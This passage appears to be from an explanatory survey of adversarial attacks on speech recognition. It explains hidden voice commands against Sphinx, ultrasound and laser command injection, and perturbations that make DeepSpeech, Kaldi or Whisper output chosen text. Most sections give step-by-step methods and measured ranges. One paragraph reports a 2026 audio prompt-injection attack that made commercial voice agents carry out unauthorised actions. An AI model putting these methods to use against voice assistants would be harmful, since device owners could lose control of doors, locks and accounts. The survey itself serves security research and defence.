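The improved attack needs only a sound that takes Sphinx through the right phonemes in the right order, not one that imitates a recording. Many sequences of coefficients do that. The sound can also be much faster than speech, because Sphinx relies much less than people do on the normal length of speech sounds. A phoneme normally lasts about a dozen frames, or 120 milliseconds. Sphinx divides each phoneme into three parts, and each part may last a single frame, so three frames are enough. The team aimed for four frames per phoneme and added more where Sphinx misrecognized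 the sound.

The attack builds the sound one frame at a time:

1. Look up the phonemes of the command in Sphinx's dictionary and list their parts in order.
2. For the next part, take the centres of the eight bell-shaped curves that Sphinx stores for it. Each centre is a list of 39 numbers that Sphinx would accept as a typical example of that part.
3. For each centre, calculate the 13 coefficients that would bring Sphinx's 39 numbers closest to it, and keep the best of the eight results.
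4. Search for sound samples that produce these 13 coefficients.
5. Add the samples to the recording and return to step 2.

Step 3 takes some calculation because 26 of the 39 numbers describe how the coefficients change over time. Sphinx measures a coefficient's rate of change as its value two frames later minus its value two frames earlier. If the coefficient was 3 two frames ago and the target rate is 2, it has to be 5 two frames from now, but other targets may require a different value. The attacker finds the best compromise with least squares, a standard method that minimizes the sum of the squared errors.

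In step 4, the attacker looks for a frame x that minimises

‖MFCC(x) − y‖²

where y stands for the 13 coefficients from step 3. The first 250 of the frame's 410 samples overlap with the previous frame and are already fixed. That leaves 160 samples to choose and only 13 numbers to match, so the result need not resemble a voice. If the search doesn't reach the target exactly, the next round of step 3 takes the coefficients it did reach as its starting point.

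The team builds the command frame by frame rather than all at once because Sphinx keeps only its 100 most promising interpretations as it processes the audio. If the intended interpretation drops out of the top 100 partway through, Sphinx won't recognize the command, even if the complete sound matches it perfectly.

### Playing the sound in a room

Sphinx recognised these sounds when it received them as audio files, but not when a loudspeaker played them. The search often produced sharp spikes that a loudspeaker's membrane cannot move fast enough to reproduce, so the researchers added a penalty for spikes. They also played and recorded a minute of sound to learn how their equipment altered the coefficients, but neither measure was enough.

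They finally made playback part of the search. The computer played each candidate, recorded it, and compared the recording's coefficients with the target coefficients. It then shifted the target by the difference. For example, if the target coefficient was 5.0 and the recording had 4.6, the next target was 5.4. The computer did this 50 times for each frame and kept the best version.

The command "okay google, take a picture" took 32 hours to make and lasts about a second. The researchers played it 100 times from half a metre away, and Sphinx recognised it 82 times. Online workers produced 377 transcriptions of commands made with the white-box attack, and the researchers judged that only one transcription had the right meaning. Three-quarters of the transcriptions had no word in common with the command, and 10% got at least half the phonemes right.

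In another test, the team placed a hidden command between two phrases spoken by a person and asked workers to transcribe the recording. Only 24% tried to write anything for the middle part, so most did not take it for speech. They could still hear the command, which sounded rather like white noise. The team left open whether an attacker could make such commands sound like music instead.

The sound worked, but the team had made it for one particular loudspeaker and tested it in a room with almost no echo or background noise. Carlini and colleagues said in their conference slides that the white-box attack does not tolerate background noise, whereas the black-box one does.

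### What Sphinx can and cannot show

Sphinx was already an old design in 2016. According to *Google voice search* by Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015), Google had replaced Gaussian mixtures, the sets of bell-shaped curves that Sphinx uses, with neural networks in 2012. The black-box attack therefore targeted a modern recogniser, while the white-box attack achieved its much more impressive listening results against a type of system that large companies had abandoned. Some software still used Sphinx, including the voice commands of the Gnome desktop for Linux. Its maintainers later called its technology "quite antiquated" (CMUSphinx, 2022).

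The attack relies on Sphinx's older design. An attacker can read the exact numbers to aim for from the centres of the curves, and the score that Sphinx gives a sound is simple enough for least squares. A neural network stores no such list of typical examples, so an attacker has to follow its gradients instead, which Carlini and colleagues left to future work.

The experiment proves that a recogniser can accept a sound as a command when almost no listener understands it, but it gives no evidence that this was possible on phones in 2016, where people still understood 41% of the distorted commands.

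### Attacks that use only signal processing

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, returned to the black-box approach and made it faster. They start with a recording that the target already recognises and alter it in one or more of four ways:

- They cut it into windows of a few milliseconds or less and reverse each one.
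- They keep the strength of each frequency but give it a random phase.
- They add loud tones above 8,000 Hz, which recognisers usually filter out before doing anything else.
- They speed it up.

Reversal works because recognisers mostly use the strength of each frequency, which stays the same when a sound is played backwards. For example, the samples (1, 2, 4, 3) and (3, 4, 2, 1) contain the same frequencies at the same strengths. In practice the match is only approximate, because each of a recogniser's frames covers many of the reversed windows. The breaks between the windows make the speech sound harsh and noisy to a listener.

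Shorter windows distort the speech more, and no recogniser in the study could recognise speech processed with windows shorter than 1 millisecond. The attacker can therefore start at 1 millisecond and lengthen the windows by half a millisecond at a time until the target recognises the command. This took fewer than ten queries for the commercial systems. Each version takes a fraction of a second to produce, compared with 32 hours for the Sphinx attack.

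The team tested 12 systems, seven of them proprietary. Ten transcribed speech, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and the other two, both from Microsoft, identified speakers. For every system and every phrase tested on it, the team found at least one distorted version that worked. The two speaker-identification systems still attributed the distorted recordings to the right person, so a voice check would not necessarily stop an attacker who has a recording of the owner.

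They also played the sounds to seven of the recognisers through a loudspeaker about 30 cm from the microphone. Google's and Microsoft's recognisers transcribed all four test phrases correctly, IBM's and Houndify's each got three right, and Wit.ai's got two. Kaldi-DNN, an open-source system, failed on all four until the researchers used less distorted versions.

Abdullah and colleagues did not test whether people understood the results. They argued that online listening tests leave too much uncontrolled, such as the listener's age, hearing and headphones, and that established research on hearing already shows why such sounds are hard to follow. That research is a weak substitute for a listening test, because it can explain why reversed windows make speech less clear but can't be used to predict how many people would understand a particular recording of "open the door". The researchers chose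 the worst-sounding versions by ear, the same method that led the 2016 team to pick the wrong "Call 911". They also knew about priming, and they withhold the text of the commands on their demonstration page because anyone who has read it will understand the recordings immediately.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that many recognisers accept badly distorted speech, but much weaker evidence that the commands are hidden from listeners. It also describes the 2016 attack as requiring full knowledge of the recogniser and working only on older designs. That description fits the attack on Sphinx but leaves out the one on Google's recogniser.

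Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) point out in *SoK* that attacks of this kind depend little on the model behind the features, because engineers wrote the feature calculation by hand and many systems share it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that neural recognisers increasingly skip the last step of this calculation, which reduces the mel-band energies to 13 coefficients, and use the energies directly. This keeps more of the detail that the 2015 method removed. But the band energies still ignore phase, so reversing short windows should continue to work.

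Newer attacks can be much less conspicuous. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one that disguises its changes to the audio as natural reverberation. Against 13 models that process sound and text together, its average success rate was 79% to 96%, depending on the type of misbehaviour. It also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure carry out unauthorised actions.

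## Voice commands sent as ultrasound

People near the phone could hear the distorted commands of 2015 and 2016, even when they couldn't make out the words. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) and *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) independently showed how to send commands that people should not hear at all. Both used ultrasound, sound above the upper limit of human hearing at about 20 kHz. The attack exploits the microphone, which turns the ultrasound into an ordinary recording of speech. The recogniser's model transcribes that recording correctly, so the attacker doesn't need gradients or any knowledge of how the model works.

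### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

In a phone's microphone, a thin diaphragm turns sound into a voltage, an amplifier strengthens it, a low-pass filter removes frequencies above about 20 kHz, and a converter turns the rest into numbers. The filter should stop ultrasound, but the diaphragm and amplifier alter the signal before it gets there. A filter in front of the amplifier would weaken the attack, though *MetaGuardian* (2025) points out that commercial microphones are difficult to change.

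An ideal microphone would multiply the incoming sound s by a constant. A real one also adds a little of its square:

output = A·s + B·s²

A microphone's output is approximately As + Bs², where s is the incoming sound and B is much smaller than A. Squaring a sound made of two tones creates new tones at the sum and the difference of their frequencies. In *BackDoor*, Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury (2017) played tones of 40 and 50 kHz together, and the microphone recorded a 10 kHz tone that nobody in the room could hear. They found the same effect in phones, a laptop, a smartwatch, a camera and hearing aids. They used it to send data and to jam hidden microphones, not to give commands.

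To send speech, the attacker makes the command's waveform, m(t), vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone called the carrier, much as an AM radio station does. If the carrier has frequency f_c, the transmitted sound is

s = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πf_c t)

Since cos²(x) = ½ + ½ cos(2x), the squared part of the microphone's output is

B·s² = (B/2)·(1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²) + (B/2)·(1 + m(t))² · cos(4πf_c t)

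The device's own filter removes the last term, which lies around twice the carrier frequency, and A·s, which is still ultrasound. This leaves a constant, the command as B·m(t), and a distortion, (B/2)·m(t)². Without the 1 in the formula for s, the attacker would transmit only m(t)·cos(2πf_c t), and squaring would produce the distortion without the command.

For example, suppose m(t) is a 2 kHz tone and the carrier is 25 kHz. The output then contains these frequencies:

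| Part of the output | Frequencies (kHz) | After a 20 kHz filter |
|---|---|---|
| A·s | 23, 25, 27 | None |
| B·s², low part | 0 (a constant), 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 |
| B·s², high part | 46, 48, 50, 52, 54 | None |

The 4 kHz tone is the distortion, which Zhang and colleagues leave out of their list of frequencies. Its amplitude is a quarter of that of the 2 kHz tone. In speech, the distortion is usually too weak to stop a recogniser from identifying the command.

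The attacker must choose a carrier frequency high enough to make the whole signal inaudible. If the command contains frequencies up to 6 kHz, the transmitted sound extends 6 kHz below the carrier, so the carrier must be above 26 kHz to keep the sound above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing. The ultrasound must also be loud, because the amplitude of the recovered speech is proportional to the square of the ultrasound's amplitude. Halving the ultrasound's amplitude cuts the speech's amplitude to a quarter.

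### DolphinAttack

Zhang and colleagues first checked how well speech survives the conversion. They played the word "Hey" to a Samsung phone, once as normal sound and once on a 25 kHz carrier, and compared the MFCCs of each recording with those of the original. The distortion score was 3.1 for normal sound and 7.6 for ultrasound. Recognisers can generally handle scores below 8.

They then attacked 16 kinds of device, including phones, computers, a smartwatch, an Amazon Echo smart speaker and an Audi car, running seven recognition systems between them. A laboratory signal generator drove an ultrasonic loudspeaker with an output of 125 dB, measured at 10 cm. In most tests, the device sat on a table with a microphone facing the loudspeaker and background noise of about 55 dB. For the command tests, the researchers first woke the assistant by hand. An attempt counted as a success only if the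 recogniser got every word right. For eight of the devices, the table gives the greatest distance at which the attack worked.

| Device | Command | Wake word |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | not tested |
| iPhone 6s | 4 cm | 12 cm |
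| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 cm |

Only the first three accepted commands from more than a metre away. Half of the 16 models accepted them only within 30 cm or not at all. The iPhones all ran Siri, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between them mainly to the microphones, amplifiers and filters. The recogniser also made some difference, since on the same iPhone SE, Siri accepted commands from 30 cm and voice search in Google Chrome from 16 cm.

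Zhang and colleagues write that the commands worked on all the hardware they tested, but they list a failure for the iPhone 6 Plus in their table. In discussing defences, they also cite that phone's microphone as one that resists the attack well.

Noise made longer commands much less reliable. The team played recorded background sounds while attacking an Apple Watch. "Turn on airplane mode" worked every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. The shorter command "Hey Siri" still worked 90% of the time with street noise.

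Portable equipment had a much shorter range. With a Samsung phone as the transmitter, the attack reached an Apple Watch from 2 cm away. It worked every time with a 23 kHz carrier and never with a 24 kHz one, because the phone's loudspeaker plays some ultrasonic frequencies much better than others. Carriers of 20 and 21 kHz also worked, but people could hear a sound like crickets. Adding an amplifier, an ultrasonic transducer and a battery, which together cost less than $3, increased the range to 27 cm.

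To test Siri's check on the owner's voice, the team trained it on one synthetic voice and tried "Hey Siri" in 89 others. Siri accepted 35 of them. The team also built a working "Hey Siri" from pieces of the words "he", "cake", "city" and "carry", spoken in the voice Siri was trained on. An attacker could do the same with recordings of the owner saying other things. These tests are weak evidence about real owners, because the owner's voice in them was synthetic.

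### More power, and a loudspeaker that gives the attack away

Song and Mittal describe how to prepare the sound step by step:

1. Remove everything above 8 kHz from a recording of the command.
2. Convert the recording to 192,000 samples a second, because the usual 48,000 cannot represent frequencies above 24 kHz.
3. Multiply it by a 30 kHz carrier, which moves the speech to between 22 and 38 kHz.
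4. Add the carrier itself, which supplies the 1 in the formula.

They played the result through an ordinary hi-fi amplifier and a tweeter in a closed meeting room. With 18.7 watts of power, "OK Google, turn on airplane mode" worked in all 50 attempts on an Android phone 3 metres away. "Alexa, add milk to my shopping list" worked in 40 of 50 attempts on an Echo 2 metres away. The team suggest that the Echo was harder to reach because plastic covers its microphone.

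Increasing the power from 9.2 to 23.7 watts extended the range from 2.2 to 3.5 metres for the phone and from 1.5 to 2.4 metres for the Echo. For both devices, 2.6 times the power gave about 1.6 times the range. Range therefore grew roughly with the square root of power, so doubling the range would take about four times the power.

Song and Mittal report no listening test, and Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) say in another paper called *Inaudible Voice Commands* that the sound was partly audible. A loudspeaker's diaphragm and amplifier also add a little of the signal's square. At high power, the attacker's loudspeaker therefore turns some of the ultrasound into audible speech, and people nearby can hear the command.

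Roy and colleagues avoided this by splitting the signal. Suppose one loudspeaker plays only the carrier, cos(2πf_c t), and another plays only m(t)·cos(2πf_c t). Apart from ultrasound, squaring the first signal gives only a constant, which is inaudible, and squaring the second gives m(t)²/2, a garbled version of the command. The two signals combine in the target's microphone, which recovers m(t) as before.

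The garbled sound can still attract attention, so they also cut the command into narrow bands of frequencies and played each band through different loudspeakers. This makes the leakage from each loudspeaker weaker and, according to their analysis, concentrates it below 50 Hz, where human hearing is poor. To decide where to cut, they calculated the total leakage L(f) at each frequency f and compared it with the quietest sound that a person can hear there, T(f). They chose the cuts that maximise

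the smallest value of T(f) − L(f) over all frequencies

A positive result means the leakage is below the threshold of hearing everywhere. The array had 61 small ultrasonic loudspeakers. Thirty played six bands of the command, with five for each band, and the other 31 played the carrier. At its most audible frequency, the leakage was almost 5 dB above the hearing threshold without the cuts between bands and 5 to 10 dB below it with them.

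The array used only 6 watts, but its wake words reached an Echo from about 7 metres and phones from 8 to 9 metres. Complete commands had a slightly shorter range. Roy and colleagues wanted to know whether someone in a parked car could control the devices in nearby homes. The attack worked from outside a house with the windows open, but failed when the doors and windows were closed.

### Commands sent by laser

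Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, discovered that the small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as if it were sound. The attacker points a laser at the microphone's opening and varies the laser's brightness to match the command's waveform. The microphone's voltage follows the brightness, so the attack needs no ultrasonic carrier and does not depend on squaring. Light also passes through a closed window much more easily than ultrasound does.

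To find the cause, the researchers opened a microphone and aimed a laser at different parts. The signal was strongest when the light hit the chip that reads the diaphragm's movement, probably because light creates small currents in the chip. Covering the chip with opaque resin stopped this effect, but the microphone still responded when they aimed the laser at the diaphragm. The researchers think the light makes the diaphragm move slightly.

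The researchers tested 17 devices with four commands, such as "open the garage door". An attack counted as successful only if the device recognised each command three times in a row. At 30 cm, a Google Home speaker needed 0.5 milliwatts of laser power and a Samsung Galaxy S9 phone needed 60 milliwatts. The other devices fell in between. The legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States is 5 milliwatts.

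For longer distances, the team focused the laser with a telephoto lens. At 5 milliwatts, the laser controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres away, the full length of their corridor. At 60 milliwatts, most of the smart speakers responded from at least 50 metres, but the three phones responded only from 5 to 10 metres. In another test, a 5-milliwatt beam from a bell tower 75 metres away controlled a Google Home through a closed double-glazed window.

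The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and has to aim precisely. The owner may notice the spot of light, or see or hear the device respond. To avoid being noticed, an attacker can start by turning the device's volume down, and can use an infrared laser, whose light is invisible. For safety, the team tried infrared only at 30 cm.

A successful command could have serious effects because the devices did little to check who was speaking. The smart speakers let unknown voices unlock doors. The phones and tablets checked for the owner's voice only in the wake word. The team trained three phones and a tablet on a woman's voice, then found a match for each device among 18 synthetic voices. This is better evidence than the DolphinAttack test because the owner's voice was human. One smart lock asked for a spoken PIN but allowed unlimited guesses. At 13 seconds per guess, trying every four-digit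 PIN takes about 36 hours.

### Newer ultrasound attacks

Researchers have since made ultrasound attacks easier to hide. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, presented in 2023, Xia, Chen and Xu used frequencies between 16 and 20 kHz, which ordinary loudspeakers can play. An attacker can therefore send the command over the internet and have the victim's own device play it.

Ning, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, aimed for long range with equipment that fits in a bag. They report that a later version of DolphinAttack had reached an iPhone X from 19.8 metres, but needed 40 loudspeakers and an external power supply. In their own device, a 3D-printed structure in front of the loudspeakers strengthens the ultrasound and blocks audible leakage. At 8.85 metres, the device succeeded 76% of the time on average against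 Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and two Chinese assistants, XiaoAI and Xiaoyi. It sends each command five times. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time, but they may not be, since a badly placed phone could make all five fail.

An attacker can also send the ultrasound through a table. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attached a small transmitter to the underside, where the victim wouldn't see it. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which distorts the command. Their system uses microphones to locate the phone, then adjusts the command to compensate for the distortion. The command uses a voice cloned from about five seconds of the victim's speech. The system woke the assistants on six smartphones with a median success rate above 89.8%, although waking an assistant is often easier than getting it to recognise a full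 command.

Commands sent as ultrasound also work on newer assistants built on language models that process sound directly. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) reports a listening study in which participants seldom noticed the ultrasound.

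## Making a recording transcribe as a chosen sentence

The distorted and ultrasonic commands are new sounds that an attacker plays in a room. An attacker can also alter an existing recording so slightly that people still hear the original sentence, while a recogniser transcribes a different one. This is the audio version of the altered panda image, but nobody managed it for arbitrary sentences until 2018.

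### Why speech is harder than images

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 possible answers and computes a logit for each, so an attacker can raise the target's logit directly. A speech recogniser can output far too many sentences to score each one, so networks such as DeepSpeech instead give probabilities for single letters in each short frame of sound, and a separate decoding step turns these into text. An attacker who wants the text "open the door" has to work out which frames should produce each letter, and many different timings give the same sentence.

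Another obstacle is that the attacker needs the gradient with respect to the sound samples, so backpropagation has to run through the MFCC calculation as well as the network. Training never requires this because it treats the coefficients as fixed inputs.

### Houdini

A standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate, the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. It changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, replaced it with

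P( score of correct sentence − score of rival sentence < γ ) × word error rate

where γ is a random number from a standard bell curve. The probability is 50% when the two sentences have equal scores and about 98% when the rival leads by 2. Because it changes smoothly with the scores, the attacker can follow its gradient.

The team attacked a network similar to DeepSpeech 2, which normally had a word error rate of 12%. With the smallest of four perturbation budgets, an attack using the network's ordinary training loss raised the rate to 20%, and one using Houdini raised it to 46.5%. In a listening test at that budget, people heard an original and its altered version, then one of them again, and had to say which it was. They could distinguish 53.73% of the altered recordings, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

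These attacks were untargeted. When the team tried to produce a particular sentence, the network's transcription moved closer to it only if the target sounded like the original. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the transcription was "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". With less similar targets, the transcription was wrong but not necessarily closer to the target.

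Cisse and colleagues also played altered recordings to an Android phone running Google Voice. It transcribed "her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". They give only a few such examples and no success rate, so the test shows that transfer can happen but not how often.

### A genetic search on single words

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, avoided the problem of alignment by attacking a classifier that labels one-second clips of single words, such as "yes", "stop" and "left". Their attacker sees the probability of each label but knows nothing about the model's structure or weights. The attack uses a genetic algorithm:

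1. Make a set of copies of the clip, each with random noise added to some of its samples.
2. Score each copy by the probability that the classifier gives to the target word. Stop if the classifier already chooses that word.
3. Pick pairs of copies, favouring those with high scores, and mix the samples of each pair to make a new copy.
4. Occasionally add a little more random noise, then return to step 2.

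The noise affects only the lowest 8 bits of each 16-bit sample, so it changes each sample by at most 255 on a scale that runs to 32,768. The team tried to turn each of 500 clips into each of nine other words. The attack succeeded 87% of the time within 500 rounds, and the median clip took 37 seconds. When 23 people labelled successful examples, they chose the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's target 0.6% of the time.

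Choosing among a few words is much closer to image classification than to transcribing a sentence, and the team left sentences to future work. They chose a genetic algorithm partly because they mistakenly believed there was no efficient way to compute gradients through the MFCC calculation. Carlini and Wagner's public code does this calculation in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that computes the gradients automatically.

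### Connectionist temporal classification

Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack solved the alignment problem with the CTC loss, which DeepSpeech's training also uses. Graves, Fernández and colleagues introduced this loss in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2006). Training has the same problem as the attack because a transcript does not show when each letter was spoken.

DeepSpeech divides sound into 50 frames a second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, to the space, and to a special blank symbol. The blank is usually written ε, although it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame, and two steps reduce it to text:

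1. Merge neighbouring symbols that are the same.
2. Remove the blanks.

For example, a a b ε ε b becomes a b ε b and then a b b. The blanks preserve the double letter, since a a b b b b would become a b.

The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the alignments that reduce to it. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each frame the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Three alignments produce the text "a":

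- a a has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
- a ε has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
- ε a has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Together they give "a" a probability of 0.64. The CTC loss is minus the natural logarithm of this, or 0.45. A real recording has far more alignments to add up. According to *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017), a text of 50 letters with no repeats has roughly 10⁴⁰ alignments over 100 frames. The computer can still calculate the sum quickly by merging alignments that have reached the same point in the text at the same frame.

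A greedy decoder takes the most likely symbol in each frame. In this example it picks two blanks and outputs nothing, although "a" is the more probable text. A beam-search decoder keeps several candidate texts and adds up the probabilities of the alignments that lead to each, which usually gives a better transcription.

### Searching for the quietest change

Carlini and Wagner adapted their image attack from 2016. The attacker knows the model completely and succeeds only if the transcription matches the target t exactly. They minimised

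‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t)  while keeping the loudness of δ at or below τ

Loudness is again the peak of δ relative to the peak of x, in decibels. As with images, minimising the peak directly did not work well, so they minimised the squared ℓ2 norm and capped the peak at τ. Whenever the attack succeeded, they lowered τ and continued from that solution, until they could find no quieter one.

In a later version of the code, which differs from the version used for the paper, the cap starts at 2,000 on the 16-bit scale. After each success, the code multiplies the cap by 0.8 or less, so the next values might be 1,600 and 1,280. A factor of 0.8 lowers the cap by about 2 dB.

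The search changes all the samples of the recording together, unlike the 2016 attack on Sphinx, which built a command frame by frame. The search took up to 5,000 steps, or about an hour for one recording on a single graphics card. Processing ten recordings at once reduced this to a few minutes each.

### A second stage with a fixed alignment

The CTC loss makes the perturbation louder than necessary. If the target is "ABCD" and the network already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter has to change, but the optimiser can still lower the loss by making the network more confident in the "A". Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage that stops optimising a frame once its symbol is right.

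This stage needs to know which symbol belongs in each frame. Trying every alignment would take far too long, so they took the alignment that the first stage had produced and kept it fixed. For each frame, the loss is then the same kind of margin as in their image attack:

max( highest other score − target symbol's score, 0 )

The published paper gives the two scores in the opposite order. Minimising that version would lower the target's score, which contradicts the paper's explanation, so the order given here is almost certainly the intended one.

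The second stage minimises ‖δ‖² plus the sum of these losses, each multiplied by its own constant cᵢ. The constants are separate because some characters are harder to produce than others, and a single constant large enough for the hardest character would weight the others too heavily.

The perturbations became 7 dB quieter on average, but they were guaranteed to work only against the greedy decoder. With beam search, the transcription was often closer to the target sentence than to the original without matching the target exactly.

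### Results on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection, and randomly chose ten wrong sentences as targets for each. The first stage succeeded for every pair of recording and target. They also tried music, silence and very long targets. The table converts their decibel figures into the perturbation's peak amplitude and power, each as a share of the recording's.

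| Task | Distortion | Amplitude | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to another sentence | −31 dB (mean) | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| The same, greedy decoder only | −38 dB (mean) | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| Speech to 50 characters a second | −18 dB (mean) | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| Classical music to speech | −20 dB (mean) | 10% | 1% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% | under 0.003% |

The paper does not define the "over 99.9% similar" of its abstract, but the figure fits the power column, since 100% minus 0.08% is 99.92%. In amplitude, the same perturbation is 2.8% of the recording. The distortion varied widely, with 95% of results between −15 and −45 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation has 18% of the recording's peak amplitude and 3% of its power, so the loudest examples fall well short of 99.9% similarity even by power.

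People can often hear the difference between an original recording and the altered version. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (2018) described the two as sounding identical, but Carlini and Wagner call the difference subtle on their page of recordings. In a listening study reported by *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), listeners who compared original recordings with ones made by the 2018 method preferred the original 82% of the time. That study attacked a different recogniser, and a listener can notice some noise without hearing the hidden sentence.

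DeepSpeech can transcribe at most 50 characters per second, because it outputs at most one per frame. At that rate, every frame must hold a character of the target, so only one alignment is possible and the attack doesn't need its first stage to find it. In a conference talk, Carlini and Wagner played a recording of a ten-word sentence about people staring at a table, altered so that DeepSpeech transcribed it as the first 36 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

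For music, they used five-second clips and up to four times as many optimisation steps. In one demonstration, DeepSpeech originally detected no words in a few seconds of a Bach cello suite. After the attack, it transcribed the clip as "speech can be embedded in music".

Making speech transcribe as silence took the smallest change, which helps explain why longer recordings were easier to attack. In a long recording, the attacker can suppress unwanted sounds and keep those that nearly fit the target, whereas a short one may lack the necessary sounds, so the attacker has to create them. Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB to the change required.

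### Why one gradient step fails

The fast gradient sign method did not produce chosen sentences when applied to sound samples instead of pixels. Carlini and Wagner plotted the CTC loss for one recording as they moved away from it in two directions, one given by the gradient sign and the other leading to an adversarial example found by the iterative attack. The loss fell faster at first in the gradient sign direction, but it soon levelled off well above the value of about 10 at which DeepSpeech wrote the target, while the loss in the other direction kept falling.

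They attribute this to the MFCC calculation and the recurrent network, which passes information from frame to frame through many non-linear steps. A gradient taken at the original recording is therefore a poor approximation further from it. A single gradient step could still cause untargeted errors, but iterative methods caused them with less distortion.

The paper presents this as evidence that audio lacks the near-linear behaviour behind image attacks. The contrast is weaker than it appears, because the one-step method also nearly always failed to produce a chosen label on ImageNet photographs. Part of the difficulty comes from aiming for a particular output, whether the input is a picture or a sound.

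### Noise, compression and loudspeakers

The quietest perturbations stopped producing the chosen transcription when random noise was added to the recording, even if the noise was too weak to affect DeepSpeech's transcription of normal speech. Rounding to 16-bit values could also undo the attack, so Carlini and Wagner added random noise while searching for the perturbation to prevent this.

Carlini and Wagner used expectation over transformation, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle, so that the perturbation would survive stronger noise, at −30 dB. This perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude.

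MP3 compression posed a different problem because it has no usable gradient. The researchers compressed the recording when computing the loss, but calculated the gradient as if compression changed nothing. Each step was slightly wrong, but the errors averaged out enough for the search to succeed. Surviving compression required a perturbation about 15 dB louder, or between five and six times the amplitude. Added to the −31 dB average, that increase would bring the perturbation to 16% of the recording's amplitude.

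None of the recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. The attacker had to deliver the file directly to the recogniser, which limited the practical threat. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) overcame this limit for short phrases later that year.

### One perturbation for many recordings

The attack also needs a new search for each recording, so it cannot alter live speech. Carlini and Wagner asked whether adding a single sound could make any recording transcribe as a chosen phrase. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, found a sound that makes most speech transcribe incorrectly, which is easier than making it transcribe as a chosen phrase.

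A speech version of the universal image attack was run on 5,000 recordings. The image version uses DeepFool to push a picture over a decision boundary, while the speech version takes small gradient sign steps that raise the CTC loss for the original transcription. To exclude trivial misspellings, an attack counted as a success only if the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced exceeded half the length of the original transcription.

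On new recordings, a nine-second perturbation averaging −32 dB succeeded against DeepSpeech 89.06% of the time. At −42 dB, the rate was 56%. The same sounds worked less reliably on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a network with a different structure, succeeding 42% of the time at −32 dB and 63% at −30 dB. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) addressed the harder problem of producing a chosen text.

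Newer recognisers are also vulnerable to these attacks. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, copes well with ordinary noise and unfamiliar recordings, but *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reports that white-box attacks, including ones that aimed for a chosen sentence, fooled Whisper models of every size on most recordings. Whisper marks the end of each transcript with a special marker. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) cites earlier work in which one precomputed snippet of sound made Whisper produce this marker too soon, cutting the transcript short. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes Whisper as highly vulnerable and notes that attackers have moved from computing a change for each recording to using universal snippets placed before the speech.

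## Hiding commands in songs and playing them through the air

Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings fooled DeepSpeech only when fed to it directly as files. In the same year, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, hid commands in songs, and the commands still worked when the songs were played through a loudspeaker. People often play music near their phones, and one altered song on YouTube or the radio could reach many phones at once, whereas the ultrasound attacks of 2017 needed a special transmitter close to each victim.

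### Giving a song the sound states of a command

The target was Kaldi, an open-source recogniser popular with researchers. Like Sphinx, Kaldi splits each phoneme into parts and finds words with a hidden Markov model, but it uses a neural network where Sphinx uses bell-shaped curves. For each frame of sound, the network assigns a probability to each of several thousand numbered sound states. When Yuan and colleagues ran the word "Echo" through Kaldi, the first vowel came out as one frame of state 6383 followed by seven frames of state 5760.

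The attack works as follows:

1. Produce the command with a text-to-speech program, run it through Kaldi and note the most probable state in each frame. Call this list b.
2. Shorten b by removing some of the repeated states, since recognisers need fewer frames per phoneme than people do.
3. Run the song x through Kaldi to get its own list of most probable states, g(x).
4. Use gradient descent to find a perturbation δ that brings the song's list as close as possible to the command's, without changing any sample by more than a fixed limit.

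Yuan and colleagues write the goal as minimising

‖g(x + δ) − b‖₁

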